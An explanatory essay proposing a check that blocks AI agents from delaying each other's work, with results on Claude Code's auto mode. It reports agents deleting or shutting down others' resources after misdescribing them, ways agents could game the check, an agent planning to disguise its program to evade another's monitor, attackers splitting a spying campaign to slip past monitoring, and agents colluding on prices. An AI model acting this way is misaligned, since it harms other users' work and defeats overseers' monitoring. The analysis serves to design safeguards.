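Xie and colleagues found that agents often interfere even after recognising a conflict, and that asking them to protect existing work helps only slightly. Many would probably ignore a warning too, just as one crew at Überlingen flew against its collision-avoidance advisory. The check therefore has to be able to stop the command.

Auto mode shows that such blocking can work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that asked each of 1,053 paid testers to approve one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also says that auto mode stopped an agent from deleting training jobs that were still running on hundreds of graphics processors.

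Auto mode mainly checks whether the user authorised the action, and does not estimate delays. One of its rules covers shared resources and jobs that the agent did not create. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, auto mode blocks the command because the job may belong to someone else. The same rule would probably protect the finished download without any estimate of how long it took.

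The study also casts doubt on whether asking the user saves time. If a person catches a harmful deletion 13.6% of the time, asking saves about 24 minutes of the expected 3-hour delay but adds 15. Among testers who had seen at least 50 prompts, the refusal rate fell to about 5%. At that rate, asking saves 9 minutes, which is less than the 15 it adds.

People may respond better to more informative prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Prompts from a time-to-goal check could be less frequent and include what is at stake, for example that the file would take 6 hours to replace and may belong to someone else. Nobody in this study saw such a prompt, so its effect is unknown.

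### Who should run the check

The agent itself is a poor choice to estimate the harm its actions would cause. In one ClashBench run, an agent found an audio file that a recorder was still writing to, called it "a stale 148000-frame placeholder" and replaced it. Another agent described a working model server as idle and shut it down. If these agents had estimated the harm from their own descriptions, they would have found almost none.

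A separate program can avoid this problem by ignoring the agent's explanations. Anthropic gives auto mode's reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent cannot talk it into approving a command. But the reviewing model does not receive the results of earlier commands either, so it cannot tell whether the agent found a job's number in a list or made it up.

A time-to-goal check would need facts such as a file's size and which programs are using it. It could collect these itself instead of relying on the agent. Auto mode already does something similar for code. The reviewing model receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

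The operator of a shared computer is often best placed to run the check, because the operator can see every task and apply one rule to every company's agents. However, the operator may not know what each user asked for.

Some environments have no such operator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations agree on shared rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its own agent, or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standard.

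Restricting one's own agent protects others from it but does not protect its work from them. Aircraft are different, because one avoidance system can prevent most collisions by having its aircraft climb out of the way, even if the other aircraft does nothing. A downloaded file cannot avoid being deleted in this way, so its owner needs a backup or an operator that can block the deletion if another agent does not cooperate.

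### How agents could game the check

An agent could split a harmful action into smaller ones. If the limit is 15 minutes, twelve deletions that each cause a 14-minute delay would all pass, although the delays add up to nearly 3 hours. The check would have to keep a running total of the delay to each affected task.

Agents could also claim resources early because the check protects whoever already has them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. Cancelling any of these reservations might delay the user, so a simple check would protect them all. Reservations that expire unless someone confirms them would limit such early claims.

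If the check relied on agents to state how long their work would take to replace, they would have a reason to exaggerate. An agent could make this worse by posing as many agents, a risk described in the Australian government summary *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). Because the formula adds up delays across tasks, ten invented tasks could outweigh one real one.

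The check can also give a wrong result if an agent mislabels its program. In the experiment where three Claude agents rewrote the same software in different languages, Anthropic recorded an agent planning to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. The check would therefore need ownership records that agents cannot edit.

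### When each agent passes but the group causes harm

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. If 30 agents each delay a job by 1 minute, every action passes a 15-minute limit, but the job finishes half an hour late. The agents that flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests could also have passed, because each request added almost nothing to the delay. Preventing this requires a limit on the total load, which only someone who can see the whole system can enforce.

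Agents can also divide a harmful task so that each part looks harmless. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Claude to break a spying campaign into innocent-looking pieces, then gave the pieces to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign while it was split up. Anderson also argues that a monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from another family, because copies of one model can go wrong together.

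A check on each agent can even create a deadlock. Suppose two agents each hold a lock that the other needs. Taking the other's lock would cause a long delay, so each agent's check blocks the move and both agents wait indefinitely. They need a rule for who goes first, such as the address comparison that aircraft use to choose a leader.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, as when sellers fix prices.

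A time-to-goal check would do little about miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on an American rule, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule, to pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A check that assumed everyone followed the American rule would predict no delay for the ambulance. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other, so they can solve the problem more directly by having one announce what it will do and the others adapt.

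The check is best suited to conflicts, such as the deleted download. When the three Claude agents received incompatible instructions, a working check would have paused their attempts to stop each other and referred the matter to a person, preventing much of the sabotage.

A time-to-goal check would miss collusion, because colluding agents do not delay each other. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny when they had no direct communication.

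The check could encourage collusion. A seller that cuts its prices makes it harder for rivals to reach their profit goals, so a check that counted this as a delay would discourage competition. Someone would have to specify which losses count as interference and which are a normal part of a market.

### Other safeguards and what a check would add

Several existing safeguards could also have saved the download:

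| Safeguard | How it would protect the download | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Each agent has its own storage | Some agents have to work on the same files or calendar |
| Locks | The system refuses to delete a locked file | A finished download may have no lock, and agents can delete or forget locks |
| Limited privileges | An agent cannot delete files it did not create | Agents may need wider access for legitimate work |
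| Priority rules | The earlier or more urgent task keeps the space | A fixed order ignores how much each task would lose |
| Declared intentions | A label gives the file's owner and how long they need it | Labels may be false or out of date |

Isolation and limited privileges should come first, because they require no estimates and work even against agents that do not cooperate. Xie and colleagues recommend both, along with quotas, saved copies of the system and tools that track who owns what.

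However, these safeguards need upkeep. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new ability and some tasks need access to the network or the host computer. People also grant broader permissions for convenience. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, and most of these permissions effectively allowed any command.

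A coordinator can divide up the work so that agents need less shared access. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* gives the example of moving a large software project to a new framework, with each agent responsible for a separate service. Independently deployed agents have no coordinator to divide up their work.

The check would be much more accurate if agents declared their intentions, because this would reveal part of the hidden goal. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their travel example, an agent that receives a vague request guesses the departure airport and books the wrong flight. With a form, it notices the empty field and asks for the airport. A form for shared files could list a file's owner, the last date the owner needs it, and how long it would take to replace.

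Declarations can also spread mistakes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and another created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The whole group then tried to recover the missing data, even after people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. A check that relied on the file's name would have protected an empty file.

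Training may prevent some interference from arising. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that agents will need to coordinate to avoid getting in each other's way. But Hammond and colleagues doubt that remedies that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm will help, because independent companies have their own interests.

A time-to-goal check would add most where agents have to share a resource, are allowed to interrupt each other, and could cause very different amounts of harm by doing so. For example, an operator might let urgent work stop other jobs on a shared graphics processor. Stopping a job loses the work done since its last save, which might be 5 minutes for one job and 4 hours for another. If both jobs belong to someone else, a rule based on ownership treats them alike, but the check could use the save times in the system's records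 to distinguish them.
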